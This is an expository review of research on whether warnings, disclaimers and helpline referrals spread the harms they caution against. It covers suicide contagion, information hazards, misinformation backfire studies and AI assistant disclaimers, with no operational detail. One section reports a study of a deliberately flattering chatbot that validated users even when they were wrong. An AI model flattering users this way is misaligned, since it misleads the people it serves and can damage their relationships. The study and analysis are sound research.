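# Safety caveats that transmit the harmful content they warn against

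## What a warning can pass on, and how to tell whether it does harm

A reader in distress can find free, confidential help in more than 150 countries through Find A Helpline, a directory linked from the International Association for Suicide Prevention's page *If you're in crisis, help is available right now*.

A safety caveat is a warning, disclaimer, discouragement or referral to help attached to other content. Newspapers print helpline numbers under reports of suicides, health agencies tell the public which drugs to avoid, and AI assistants add warnings to answers about dangerous activities. Such a caveat often has to mention the danger, which can teach people about it who did not already know. Researchers in suicide prevention, public health, biosecurity and AI safety have all faced versions of two empirical questions about this, which are how often it happens and whether the warning does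 enough good to make up for it.

In suicide research, "contagion" means a rise in an act caused by exposure to reports or depictions of it. The best-known example is the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide. The opposite is the Papageno effect, a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who coped with a crisis. Researchers use the word "contagion" loosely. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 340 publications and found that a fifth used it for a cluster of similar acts close together in time or place. About 62% used it to mean imitation, which the reviewers thought the most useful sense. They point out that inferring contagion from a cluster is circular, because a badly managed institution or a local economic shock could produce the same cluster without anyone copying anyone.

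Harm reduction is advice that lowers the damage of a risky act without requiring the person to give it up. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* lists information on safer drug use among its services. The organisation denies that this encourages drug use, and argues that some people will always use drugs and may be unwilling or unable to stop. Such advice can't serve its purpose without some of the detail.

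Both worries apply to dual-use questions, whose answers can serve harmless or harmful purposes and whose askers' purposes are unclear. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's assistant Claude should behave, gives the example of a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which a worried parent or a predator might send. An assistant can answer in full, refuse, or give what developers call a safe completion, an answer that helps as much as it can while leaving out operational detail.

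### The parts of a message

Suppose a parent asks an assistant about a method, M, that a teenager mentioned. A full answer might contain five kinds of sentence, in which Q, X, S and N stand in for the specifics.

| Part | Example | What it gives a reader who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "Some teenagers hurt themselves in ways parents do not recognise." | A general subject |
| Naming | "One of these ways is M." | The knowledge that M exists |
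| Operational detail | "M takes quantity Q of X, followed by step S." | The means to carry M out |
| Claim about effectiveness | "M works more often than N." | A reason to choose M |
| Caveat | "Do not try M. If someone is at risk, call a helpline." | A reason to stop, or somewhere to turn |

A claim about effectiveness is technically a kind of operational detail. It has its own row because it helps a person choose a method rather than carry one out, and because it is easy to include in a warning by accident ("M is especially deadly").

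The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) similarly distinguishes data hazards, which arise from specific data such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, which arise from a general idea without a detailed specification. Bostrom separated the two because a well-prepared person may need only the idea and can work out the rest. Naming M therefore reveals little if M is hard to carry out, but may reveal nearly everything if M is simple. He also described an evocation hazard, in which a vivid account of an event sets off psychological processes that a dry account would not. So two messages with identical rows in the table might have different effects.

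### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Objections to answers with warnings attached tend to run three claims together, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

One claim is that the operational detail raises risk, meaning that more harmful acts follow when at-risk people receive it than when they do not. This claim does not involve the caveat.

Another is that an attached caveat fails to offset the added risk. This can be true even of a caveat that works. If detail alone would lead to 10 harmful acts, detail with a warning to 8, and silence to 7, then the warning prevented two acts, but the answer as a whole still caused one more than silence would have. People who agree on these facts may still call the caveat a success because they compare 8 with 10, or call the answer a mistake because they compare 8 with 7.

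The remaining claim is that the caveat itself supplies the detail. "Never do X with Y, because it causes Z" is a warning, but it also tells the reader how to cause Z. Anthropic discusses a case of this kind, in which someone asks Claude which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. It thinks Claude can probably say what not to combine and why, since most people who ask are curious or careful, the facts are easy to find, and safety information gives little extra help to the few who would abuse it. It wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for step-by-step instructions. That judgement seems reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how many of the people who ask with bad intentions already know the answer.

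Without the hazard, little of this sort of warning is left. A writer can sometimes state the safe action instead ("use Y on its own"), though readers may be less likely to comply without a reason. Researchers have to test such a caveat by comparing different wordings, rather than by comparing a message with and without it.

### What a study would have to compare

Five conditions would separate these claims:

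- **Silence.** The person receives nothing about M.
- **Naming.** The person learns that M exists.
- **Detail.** The person learns how to carry M out.
- **Detail with caveat.** The same, with a warning or a referral to help attached.
- **Caveat without detail.** The person receives the warning or referral and no instructions.

Comparing naming M with silence measures the effect of knowing that M exists, and comparing detail with naming measures the effect of the instructions. Comparing detail plus a caveat with detail alone measures the effect of the caveat once the instructions are out. This last comparison is the easiest to run, since an experimenter only has to add or remove a line of text, but it cannot establish whether an editor should publish or an assistant should answer. That decision requires comparing detail plus a caveat with silence, or with the caveat alone if the editor or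 assistant is going to say something in any case.

Silence also needs some care. An assistant can't withhold an answer as unnoticeably as a newspaper can leave out a story. The nearest it comes is a refusal, and the person learns from it that the assistant treats the question as dangerous.

Most evidence concerns an outcome short of a harmful act: an intention, a belief, a search, or the text of an answer. No ethics board would let researchers give instructions to people at risk and count the deaths. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the text of answers from 20 language models. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each posing the same task with harmless, ambiguous and malicious intent. One of the 20 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the replies, including its own. On the ambiguous prompts, it judged 52% of direct answers unsafe, compared with 58% of high-level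 answers that stayed on the requested topic without giving procedures, and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that concretely. Uppaal and colleagues' explanation is that a general answer can still expose mechanisms, weak points or strategy.

This is a reason not to assume that an answer without steps carries no risk, but it is weaker evidence that high-level answers are as bad as direct ones. The models were not assigned a type of reply, and their high-level answers may have gone mainly to the most dangerous questions. The grader was also imprecise on ambiguous prompts. Its severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the average human score by 0.78 points, compared with 0.56 for a single human rater measured against the others. A grade of "unsafe" also doesn't establish whether any reader would have acted on the text.

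### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows what the argument depends on. Let *D* be the number of harmful acts that would follow if every at-risk asker had the detail. Let *a* be the share of those askers who would find the detail anyway, and *c* the share of acts that a caveat prevents. Suppose *D* = 10, *a* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.2, which are hypothetical values not drawn from data.

If the assistant stays silent, only the people who find the detail elsewhere can act, which leaves *aD* = 7 acts. If it gives the detail with a caveat, everyone has the detail and the caveat stops a fifth of the acts, which leaves (1 − *c*)*D* = 8. If it gives only the caveat, the caveat stops a fifth of the acts by people who find the detail elsewhere, which leaves *a*(1 − *c*)*D* = 5.6.

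The cautioned answer leads to one more act than silence would. Among people who would have found the detail anyway, the warning prevents *acD* = 1.4 acts. But people who would never have found it commit (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)*D* = 2.4 acts despite the warning.

Detail with a caveat therefore beats silence only if (1 − *c*)*D* < *aD*, which rearranges to

*c* > 1 − *a*.

The caveat would have to prevent more than 30% of acts if *a* = 0.7, more than 5% if *a* = 0.95, and more than 80% if *a* = 0.2. This condition doesn't depend on *D*, so it is the same for rare and common harms.

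The value of *a* therefore matters a great deal. It is the share of people who would find the detail, which may be much smaller than the share who could, so it can be below 1 even when the detail is online. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), a paper on research that could help weapon-makers, distinguishes bad actors by skill. Publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because they know it already or soon will. It can be risky if they are many and unskilled, since many of them would never find the fact themselves. The same answer could thus have a high *a* for one group of askers and a low one for another.

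The model leaves out people who would act without the detail, and for some harms such people surely exist. Suppose they would commit another 5 acts if they saw no caveat, and that the caveat would prevent a fifth of those too. Silence and the cautioned answer would then each leave 12 acts (0.8 × 15 for the cautioned answer), and the caveat without detail would still do best, leaving 9.6. With more than 5 such acts, the cautioned answer would leave fewer acts than silence.

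It also assumes that a caveat works equally well with and without the detail. Perhaps people heed a warning only when they understand the reason for it. But even if the bare caveat prevented nothing, it would leave 7 acts, the same as silence and fewer than the 8 with the cautioned answer. To do worse than the cautioned answer, it would have to increase harmful acts by more than about 14%. That would be a boomerang effect, in which a message produces the opposite of its intended result.

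More seriously, the model leaves out everyone who is not at risk. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the response that is best as a policy for all of them. Suppose the at-risk askers in the model are a handful among 1,000. Adding the detail to the caveat raises the number of harmful acts from 5.6 to 8, an increase of 2.4. If the detail also lets the other senders avoid more than 2.4 equally serious accidents, it is worth giving. This is the harm-reduction argument, and its strength depends on how much the detail that protects people overlaps with the detail that enables harm. The parent who asked about M, for example, needs to know the signs and what to do in an emergency, but has little use for quantity Q.

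### When attention is the hazard

So far *a* has been a fixed number that the message doesn't change. Bostrom gave a reason to doubt this. He defined an attention hazard as a case where merely drawing attention to some potent idea or data increases risk, even though the idea or data are "already known". Someone who wants to do harm has to search among an enormous number of ways to do it, and a warning that singles out the most harmful ones shortens the search. He added that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

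In the model, naming M raises *a* to *a′*, because people who have heard of M can look it up. If *a′* = 0.8, naming M alone results in 8 acts, compared with 7 under silence. A caveat that names M without explaining it results in *a′*(1 − *c*)*D* = 6.4 acts, still fewer than under silence. Once *a′* passes 0.875, the caveat does more harm than good, even though it contains no instructions.

Lewis and colleagues report two historical examples. In the first, Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, and Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and began developing its own. In the second, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote in a message of April 1999 that the group had become aware of such weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about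 how easily someone could make them. However, these are organised groups with money and time, and nobody can say what they would have done without the warnings. The cases establish that attention hazards occur, but not how large *a′* is for a person reading a health notice or an assistant's reply.

Silence can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who withheld the genetic sequence of a newly reported toxin because no antidote existed. This sharply limited the number of laboratories that could work on an antidote, and when other laboratories eventually obtained samples, their results contradicted the original finding that existing antitoxins were useless. Secrecy can also give information away. Bostrom observed that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A conspicuous refusal could raise *a* in the same way, so the figure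 of 7 acts for silence holds only if the asker does not take the silence as a hint.

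## Laboratory experiments on how people process warnings

In the model, the effect of a caveat, *c*, is a positive constant. Psychologists have suggested several reasons why it might fade over time or turn negative. A reader may remember a claim but forget that it was marked false. A warning may make its source look honest, make the content look exciting, or reveal that many other people do the forbidden thing. Some of these mechanisms affect what a reader learns, and others affect whether the reader trusts it or wants to act on it, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

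Nearly all of the experiments used students or paid volunteers who were in no danger, and measured something mild, such as a rating, a recollection or an order for a product that was never delivered. The longest follow-up was three weeks. These shared limits probably matter more than the experiments' individual flaws. They mean that the experiments can show that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect, but can't be used to estimate *c* for someone at risk.

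### Familiarity

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimated increase was 0.37 standard deviations, which is small but fairly dependable. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

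A warning that repeats a false claim could lose its effect over time, because people remember a claim longer than they remember its context, including whether someone called it false. A person who reads "it is a myth that M is safe" may remember some days later only that they heard something about M being safe.

In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues tested how repeated warnings affect memory for false claims in 32 adults aged 71 to 86 and 32 aged 18 to 25. Participants read 36 health claims, each followed by the word "true" or "false". Half of the claims appeared once and half three times. Either half an hour or three days later, participants saw the claims again with new ones mixed in, and called each one true, false or new. After half an hour, repetition helped the older group, who called 28% of the false claims true if they had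 seen them once and 17% if three times. After three days the pattern had reversed, and they called 28% of the false claims true if they had seen them once and 40% if three times. The younger group benefited from repetition at both delays.

The evidence for the reversal comes from few people and few claims. Only about 16 older adults took the three-day test, and each had seen nine false claims once and nine three times, so the gap between 28% and 40% amounts to roughly one extra mistake per person. The experiment compared three warnings with one and had no group that never saw the claims. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) point out in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* that it therefore can't establish a true backfire, meaning a stronger belief than people would have held with no correction.

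Ecker and his co-authors added the missing group. They chose 12 claims that few people had heard, half of them false, and ran three experiments with 1,718 participants in total. Some participants read only fact-checks, which repeated each claim and marked it true or false, while others read nothing. A week later, everyone rated statements that would follow if the claims were true. The scores below are for the false claims and range from 0 to 10, where a higher score means the participants reasoned more in line with the claim.

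| Experiment | Read nothing | Read only the correction, a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, reading normally | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, reading while memorising a complex pattern | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire, but the two larger ones did not. In the third, some readers were distracted, which should have made a backfire more likely because distracted readers should remember the claim better than the correction. They still scored no higher than people who had read nothing.

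The second experiment also comes close to comparing cautioned detail with silence. A week later, people who read the false claims without corrections scored 5.51. Those who read the claims and then the corrections scored 4.98, almost the same as people who had read nothing, so by then the corrections only cancelled the effect of the claims. The corrections had a much larger effect at first, as people tested immediately after reading only the corrections scored 3.65. Most of the benefit had gone within a week, which is a reason to doubt that *c* stays constant.

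Other attempts to produce the effect have mostly failed too. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, wrote news stories that denied a cause nobody had proposed. In one, a football club said that a player's absence had nothing to do with a failed drug test. Readers of these stories believed the denied cause no more than people whose version never mentioned it, whether they answered immediately or a week later. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, report a failure to replicate a backfire effect that an earlier team had found with vaccine myths.

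Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, suggest that inconsistent ratings may explain the positive results. If someone rates a claim 4 out of 10 today and would rate it 6 in three weeks for no particular reason, a correction in between will seem to have backfired. The researchers had 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart, with or without a correction after the first rating. No claim backfired more often with a correction than without one. The claims that people rated least consistently appeared to backfire most, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between consistency and backfire. An earlier review by some of the same researchers covered 31 studies and 72 outcome measures. Half of the measures used a single question, which tends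 to be less reliable than several, but every familiarity backfire in the review came from a single-question measure.

Advice to communicators has changed accordingly. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* tells readers not to let fear of a backfire stop them from correcting false claims, although the World Health Organization still advises journalists against "myth versus fact" articles about suicide.

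These findings are reassuring about false beliefs, but less so about naming a dangerous method, M. A reader who correctly remembers that "M is safe" is a myth has still learned that M exists. When a warning is true, as with "M is especially deadly", the danger is that readers will remember it accurately.

Skurnik's data also bear on this, though few people cite them for it. After three days, younger adults mistook only 11% of the claims they had seen for new ones, and older adults 21%. Across both groups, the error rate was 22% for claims seen once and 10% for claims seen three times. Some of the recognition was guesswork, particularly among the older adults, who said they had seen 28% of the claims that were actually new, compared with 7% for the younger adults. But labeling a claim "false" evidently did not stop people from learning it, and they learned it better when the label was repeated.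 Familiarity thus mainly helps people learn a claim, and it is doubtful that it also makes them wrongly believe it.

### Candour and distrust

Advertisers have long suspected that admitting a drawback makes the rest of a message more believable. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, argued that a warning should therefore put people off a product at first but attract them to it later. They reasoned that a side effect is a concrete, secondary detail, which matters less to people when an event is distant, while the general impression that the advertiser was honest still matters as much.

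In the first study, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, with or without a health warning, and could then order packs. Some expected delivery within a day and others in three months. Among those expecting quick delivery, people who saw the warning ordered fewer packs on average than those who did not (0.75 compared with 3.00), but among those expecting delivery in three months, they ordered more (5.16 compared with 0.87). The second study varied the time between the advertisement and the order. Among 74 women who used artificial sweeteners, a warning cut immediate orders from 5.50 packages to 0.33, but two weeks later, women who had seen the warning ordered more than those who had not (2.92 compared with 0.80).

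A further study tested the explanation by showing 76 men an advertisement for a hair-loss medication, with or without a warning about weight gain, and asking for ratings from 1 to 7. That day, the warning made no difference to how trustworthy the men found the advertisement. Two weeks later, men who had seen the warning rated its trustworthiness at 4.88, compared with 3.35 among those who had not seen the warning. They also found the product more attractive, by a similar margin.

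This is the clearest experimental case of a caveat with a negative *c*, but the evidence is tentative. Each group had fewer than 25 people. In the smoking study, the largest average order was 7.38 packs, with a standard deviation greater than that, so a few very large orders could have produced much of the difference. Several comparisons only just reached statistical significance, and no one received or used a product.

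If the effect is real, warnings increase people's trust in a message, which makes them more inclined to act. Learning has little to do with it, since the participants already knew the products. The effect also requires a message that promotes something. An assistant that gives instructions and adds "this is risky" is more like Steinhart's advertisements than one that only refers the user to a helpline, because the referral promotes nothing that a warning could make more credible.

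Distrust may also lead people to suspect that a denied claim is true. In a third experiment, Prike and colleagues used two stories in which the person issuing the denial had an obvious motive, such as a city spokesperson who said that a new stadium had not caused a budget deficit. When readers explained the events in their own words, they mentioned the denied cause more often than people who had never read the denial. One reasoned that if the city denied it, it was probably true. The same readers showed no such effect on rating scales. The researchers note that the written answers can mislead, because people who have never heard of a cause hardly ever mention it, which leaves almost no room for a denial to reduce mentions. Still, the reader's reasoning is sensible enough. A teenager who thinks that adults exaggerate about drugs may discount a warning for similar reasons, and could treat it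 as a sign that there is something worth knowing.

### Curiosity and reactance

Reactance is the urge to reassert a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A person who had no interest in a film may want to see it after an authority advises against it. Curiosity can have the same effect without any resentment, since a warning also suggests that the content is unusual.

In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels on violent television attract viewers or repel them. People read descriptions of programmes and rated how much they wanted to watch them, and warning labels made the violent ones more attractive. The experiments measured a stated wish to watch something legal and easily available. They are weak evidence about dangerous acts, because a viewer who gives in to curiosity about a programme risks very little.

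Social media companies have since shown similar labels to a much larger audience. Instagram covers some images with a blurred screen and a warning, which users can choose to remove. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), Victoria Bridgland, Benjamin Bellet and Melanie Takarangi found that most participants chose to look. People with more severe symptoms of poor mental health, whom the screens are supposed to protect, were no more likely than others to leave the image covered. These results suggest that a screen is a weak barrier when users can remove it with a tap. They don't establish that the screens attracted anyone, because the same people might have looked at an uncovered image too.

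Trigger warnings, which alert people to material that may recall a painful experience, have received more study. Bridgland, Payton Jones and Bellet pooled 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (2023). The warnings reliably made people more anxious before they saw the material. They had no effect on how distressed people felt while seeing it or on educational outcomes such as comprehension. In some studies the warnings did not affect whether people engaged with the material, and in others they made people more likely to choose it.

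These studies test a notice placed before content, which gives readers a chance to turn back, but few seem to take it. An assistant's opening caveat, such as "the following information is dangerous", therefore can't be relied on to make vulnerable readers stop, and might draw a few of them in. Curiosity mostly makes readers want to see the content, and so makes them more likely to learn it. Reactance can also make them want to do what the warning is about, but neither the film-rating studies nor the blurred-image studies measured that.

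Lessons about harmful techniques can have side effects. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports a trial of short videos that train people to spot manipulation, in which some viewers became slightly more willing to share certain manipulative posts.

### Norms

To show that a problem is serious, warnings often stress how common it is. The psychologist Robert Cialdini has argued that this can backfire, because people take what others do (a descriptive norm) as a guide to what is sensible or acceptable. The sentence "many people do this, and it must stop" contains a descriptive norm in favour of the act as well as an injunctive norm (disapproval) against it.

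His best-known test, described in *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (2003), took place in an Arizona national park where visitors were stealing petrified wood. The researchers left marked pieces along the paths and changed the signs at the entrances. One sign had a message that many people had removed wood in the past and a picture of several visitors taking it. Another had a request not to remove wood and a picture of a single thief behind a red bar. Visitors stole about 8% of the marked pieces with the first sign and under 2% with the second.

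*Yes!* (2008), a popular book that Cialdini wrote with Noah Goldstein and Steve Martin, also gives a figure of about 3% for no sign. By that figure, the sign that described past theft was worse than no sign, and the plain request was slightly better.

The park experiment is a partial exception to the limitation these studies share, because it counted real thefts by visitors who had not volunteered for a study. But pocketing a stone is a minor offence that almost anyone might commit on impulse, and the same nudge might not move someone toward a frightening or painful act.

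The two signs differed in how normal they made theft appear, so they affected whether visitors wanted to take a stone rather than whether they knew how. Critics of anti-drug campaigns have worried about similar lines, such as "More and more teenagers are trying M", which gives readers a reason to think that M is ordinary. This hazard is one of the easier ones to avoid, because a warning can usually drop such a sentence without losing any advice. The sentence is harder to drop when the scale of a problem is the news, as when a health agency has to explain why it is issuing an alert.

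### Disclaimers on AI systems

Experiments on AI disclaimers have so far dealt with misleading or ordinary advice rather than dangerous instructions. The largest, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), concerned flattery. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives, over eight turns, with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

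The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit labels made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective, and say they were less likely to use it again. These changes were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither label reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the system but not how much it influences them, and so may give false reassurance. That may well be correct, but the measured effects differ less than this suggests. The explicit labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 by which they lowered some ratings of the chatbot. The margins of error also allow for reductions of up to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided in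 advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so a small benefit is still possible. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for making amends under the strongest label, where the margin of error allows an improvement of at most 0.09.

One of their proposed explanations is that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels did not reduce that feeling. Another is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Both explanations separate trusting a source from acting on what it provides, a distinction that also applies to dual-use answers. A user may read "I may be wrong about this", trust the assistant a little less, and still follow the instructions.

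Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment had no comparison group that didn't, such as people who thought about the quarrel alone.

AI disclaimers raise two further worries. People may stop noticing a warning they see all the time (habituation), or they may take a disclaimer as evidence that the system knows its own limits (misplaced confidence). Misplaced confidence is Steinhart's mechanism in a new setting. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports evidence for both, but it is very thin. The study had 52 participants, who each rated around ten short passages of advice on finance, medicine or AI. The passages carried no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them.

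The evidence for habituation is that, on passages about AI, people rated the influence of the top banner at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. This difference is too small to support any conclusion. The measure is also doubtful, because participants in the no-disclaimer condition reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer they had not seen. A proper test of habituation would follow the same people over many exposures and check whether their responses weakened. The evidence for misplaced confidence comes from written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Some people clearly reason this way, but in Ibrahim's much larger sample the explicit labels lowered trust on average, at least immediately after the conversation. Neither experiment tested people again after a delay, which is when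 Steinhart's results would predict a rise in trust.

Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the chatbot's replies than add to the banner. For example, they suggest that the chatbot could ask questions that help users think through a quarrel before it takes a side.

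## Trials of suicide-related messages

Suicide researchers have run trials that come closer than those laboratory experiments to testing whether a caveat offsets the content it accompanies. In some, people read a news story about a suicide with or without information about getting help. In others, they read about someone who had come through a crisis, and one of these trials recruited only people who had recently considered or attempted suicide.

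### Adding sources of help to a news story

Many reporting guidelines recommend that journalists print sources of help alongside a story about a suicide. Williams and Witte (2017), in *Media reporting on suicide*, tested this recommendation on its own. They randomly assigned people to read a news article about a suicide, the same article with educational information and sources of help added, or an article on another subject. There were 296 participants, or about 99 per article, according to Williams's master's thesis (2015) on the experiment. All participants then answered questionnaires about their mood, their fear of death, the warning signs of suicide, and their attitudes toward suicide and seeking help.

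The researchers expected both versions of the story to worsen readers' mood and make them less afraid of death. They thought the plain version would also make suicide seem more understandable and inevitable, and that the additions would teach readers the warning signs and make them more open to seeking help. They found none of these effects, apart from a few minor exceptions.

The plain story had almost no measurable effect, so the trial could not show whether printing a helpline number offsets harm. The result is weak evidence against a separate benefit, since the additions did not even improve readers' knowledge of warning signs. But a trial with 99 people per group has a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and helpful messages about suicide seem to have smaller effects than that.

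In her doctoral dissertation, Williams later listed other weaknesses of the study. The article had no photograph, no graphic description and no mention of suicide in the headline, and it was about a high-school student, whom college students may not have identified with. The questionnaire on attitudes toward suicide was unreliable. For safety, the researchers had also excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide, and these people may be the most affected by such stories.

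In *How Do Recommended Elements in Suicide News Coverage Work?*, Ju, Scherr and Prieler report a South Korean experiment that added recommended elements one at a time to an interview with a suicide expert who had recovered from her own crisis. Some versions added statistics on suicide deaths, others added the statistics and helpline numbers, and the fullest version also reported that growing numbers of people had recovered with professional help. In total, 247 people read the interview and about 61 others read nothing. The researchers then asked participants how they would respond to a stranger who mentioned suicide, and scored their willingness to help from 1 to 7.

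Average willingness to help other people was 4.70 after the basic interview, 5.04 when the statistics were added, 4.96 when the helpline numbers were added too, and 5.11 after the fullest version. People who had read nothing scored 4.92. These differences were statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how thought-provoking readers had found the article, and even then only the fullest version clearly scored higher than the basic one. The helpline numbers made no visible difference. However, helpline numbers are mainly intended for vulnerable people, and the trial measured willingness to help others and had screened out 248 potentially vulnerable volunteers.

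### More graphic stories

Two other experiments used stories that were more likely to do harm. *Dangerous Words?* (Anestis, Bryan and colleagues, 2015) compared a detailed story about a suicide that broke some media guidelines with the same story with the violations removed, and with an article about a death from cancer. The three groups did not differ in how likely they thought they were to attempt suicide in future, even among people who had attempted it before. People with past suicidal thoughts rated a future attempt as less likely after the original story than after either of the others. Anestis and colleagues concluded that some reporting guidelines may be unnecessary.

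The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The story was a long feature that included facts about suicide and its prevention, so readers of the "bad" version also received something like a caveat. The helpful parts may have outweighed the harmful ones, or neither may have had much effect. The researchers also removed the violations all together, so the experiment can't show which guideline, if any, is unnecessary.

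In *Effects of repeated exposure to graphic suicide news articles*, Williams (2019) gave 420 psychology students either four real news articles about the suicides of people their own age, with graphic descriptions or photographs, or four neutral articles. One of the deaths had happened on their own campus. On a scale from 10 to 50, positive feelings fell by 5.85 points among students who read about suicide and by 2.65 among the others. But the groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, depression, or results on an implicit test of how quickly they paired words about themselves with words about death.

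The one hint of harm was that students who read about suicide scored slightly higher on a scale of glorifying or normalising it (8.10 compared with 7.52). The difference became borderline significant when Williams excluded 21 students who had already seen the campus story. She tested many outcomes, so one borderline result is weak evidence. Only nine students in the main analysis of vulnerability had ever attempted suicide. No group received graphic articles with sources of help attached.

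### Why a null result does not settle the matter

These experiments seem to conflict with population studies, which find that suicides rise by about 13% in the one or two months after the media report a celebrity's suicide. Williams considers the possibility that the coverage does not cause the rise. But even if it does, experiments of this size would be very unlikely to detect the effect.

Suppose that 12 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, or 2 in any two months. A rise of 13% would then add about one death for every 385,000 people over two months. A story could have this effect while leaving the average reader's mood, beliefs and suicidal thoughts unchanged, and it might even help most readers. A questionnaire given to 300 or 400 students would not detect the extra deaths.

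Questionnaires about suicidal thoughts also miss some kinds of harm. Operational detail about suicide methods can teach someone who already wants to die how to do it, even if it doesn't make anyone feel worse or want to die.

### Stories of hope and recovery

Trials of the Papageno effect test a message meant to help and leave out the harmful content. They therefore compare something like a caveat alone with no message.

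For *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019) recruited 266 adults in Austria who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year. One group read an article in which a woman described her crisis, her call to a crisis line and her recovery. Another read an interview with an expert, who gave similar advice and told the same story, but about a patient. A control group read about a campaign to rebuild a railway line. The researchers measured suicide risk by asking participants how important various reasons for living were to them, and scored the answers from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning greater risk.

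A week later, the score had fallen by 0.36 points among people who had read the woman's own account. The researchers call the effect small, at 0.18 standard deviations compared with the control group. It was larger among people with a recent attempt, but the three groups included only 51 such people. The expert interview had no statistically significant effect. Only 126 participants completed the follow-up, although those who dropped out had begun with similar risk scores.

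The control group's result is perhaps more important for caveats. Its risk score rose after reading but the rise had gone within a week. Niederkrotenthaler and Till considered two explanations. Participants had volunteered for a study that mentioned suicide and may have been disappointed to receive an article about a railway. But the article also carried a box with details of a crisis line, and two earlier studies had suggested that brief messages urging people to seek help can have unwanted effects on vulnerable people. All three articles had this box, so the trial can't isolate its effect. A bare helpline notice is the most common safety caveat, but its effect on people at risk is uncertain.

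*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled individual participants' data from trials of this kind. The estimates below are differences from control groups, in standard deviations. For suicidal thoughts, a negative number is an improvement.

| Outcome and readers | Trials | People analysed | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
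|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, vulnerable readers | 6 | 569 | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |
| Suicidal thoughts, all readers | 6 | 1,138 | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
| Suicidal thoughts, vulnerable readers, including stories told by experts and peers | 8 | 876 | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01) |
| Attitudes to seeking help or intention to seek it, vulnerable readers | 4 | 362 | 0.14 (−0.15 to 0.43) |

Personal accounts of recovery therefore seem to help vulnerable readers a little, at least for a few weeks, but the evidence is weaker than a pooled estimate might suggest. Four of the eight trials counted people as "vulnerable" if their suicidal thoughts were above the sample's median, which may not be high among the general public. The researchers made vulnerable readers the main analysis only after they had registered their plan, and several of them had run the original trials. The trials also showed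 no clear benefit for help-seeking, which helplines and advice to seek help are meant to increase.

A newer trial reports much larger effects. Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025), in *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, showed 354 adults ten posts, either by a fictional influencer who had survived a suicide attempt or about the Austrian boy scouts. Among people who saw the influencer's posts, the average score for suicidal thoughts fell from 2.03 to 1.33, and the intention to seek help rose from 5.07 to 5.92 on a seven-point scale. Both measures barely changed in the control group.

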